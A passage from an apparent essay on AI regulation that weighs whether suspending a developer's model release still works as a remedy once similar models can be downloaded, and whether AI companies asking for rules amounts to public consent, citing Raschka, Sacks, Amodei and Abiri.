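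By Raschka's estimate, the 18-day withdrawal of Fable 5 kept its abilities from the public for the whole period, but a year-long suspension would do so for only about the first three months. After that, people could download a similar model, and the company would keep losing customers without the suspension making anyone much safer. If that delay keeps shrinking, suspending a company will become a weaker remedy than it was for robotaxis.

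Uber and Waymo lobbied mainly for permission to operate. Several leaders of AI companies now ask the government to restrain their companies, which could produce stronger laws than the earlier cases suggest. A self-interested request can still lead to a useful rule, even if David Sacks is right to call Amodei's plan an attempt at regulatory capture.

A developer's request for rules is not public consent, however. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that the company created to review its decisions about what people may post. Careful procedures can make a company's decisions fairer, but they do not justify its power to make them. The same objection would apply if the largest developers chose the pace of AI development for everyone else, even if that pace was slower than today's.
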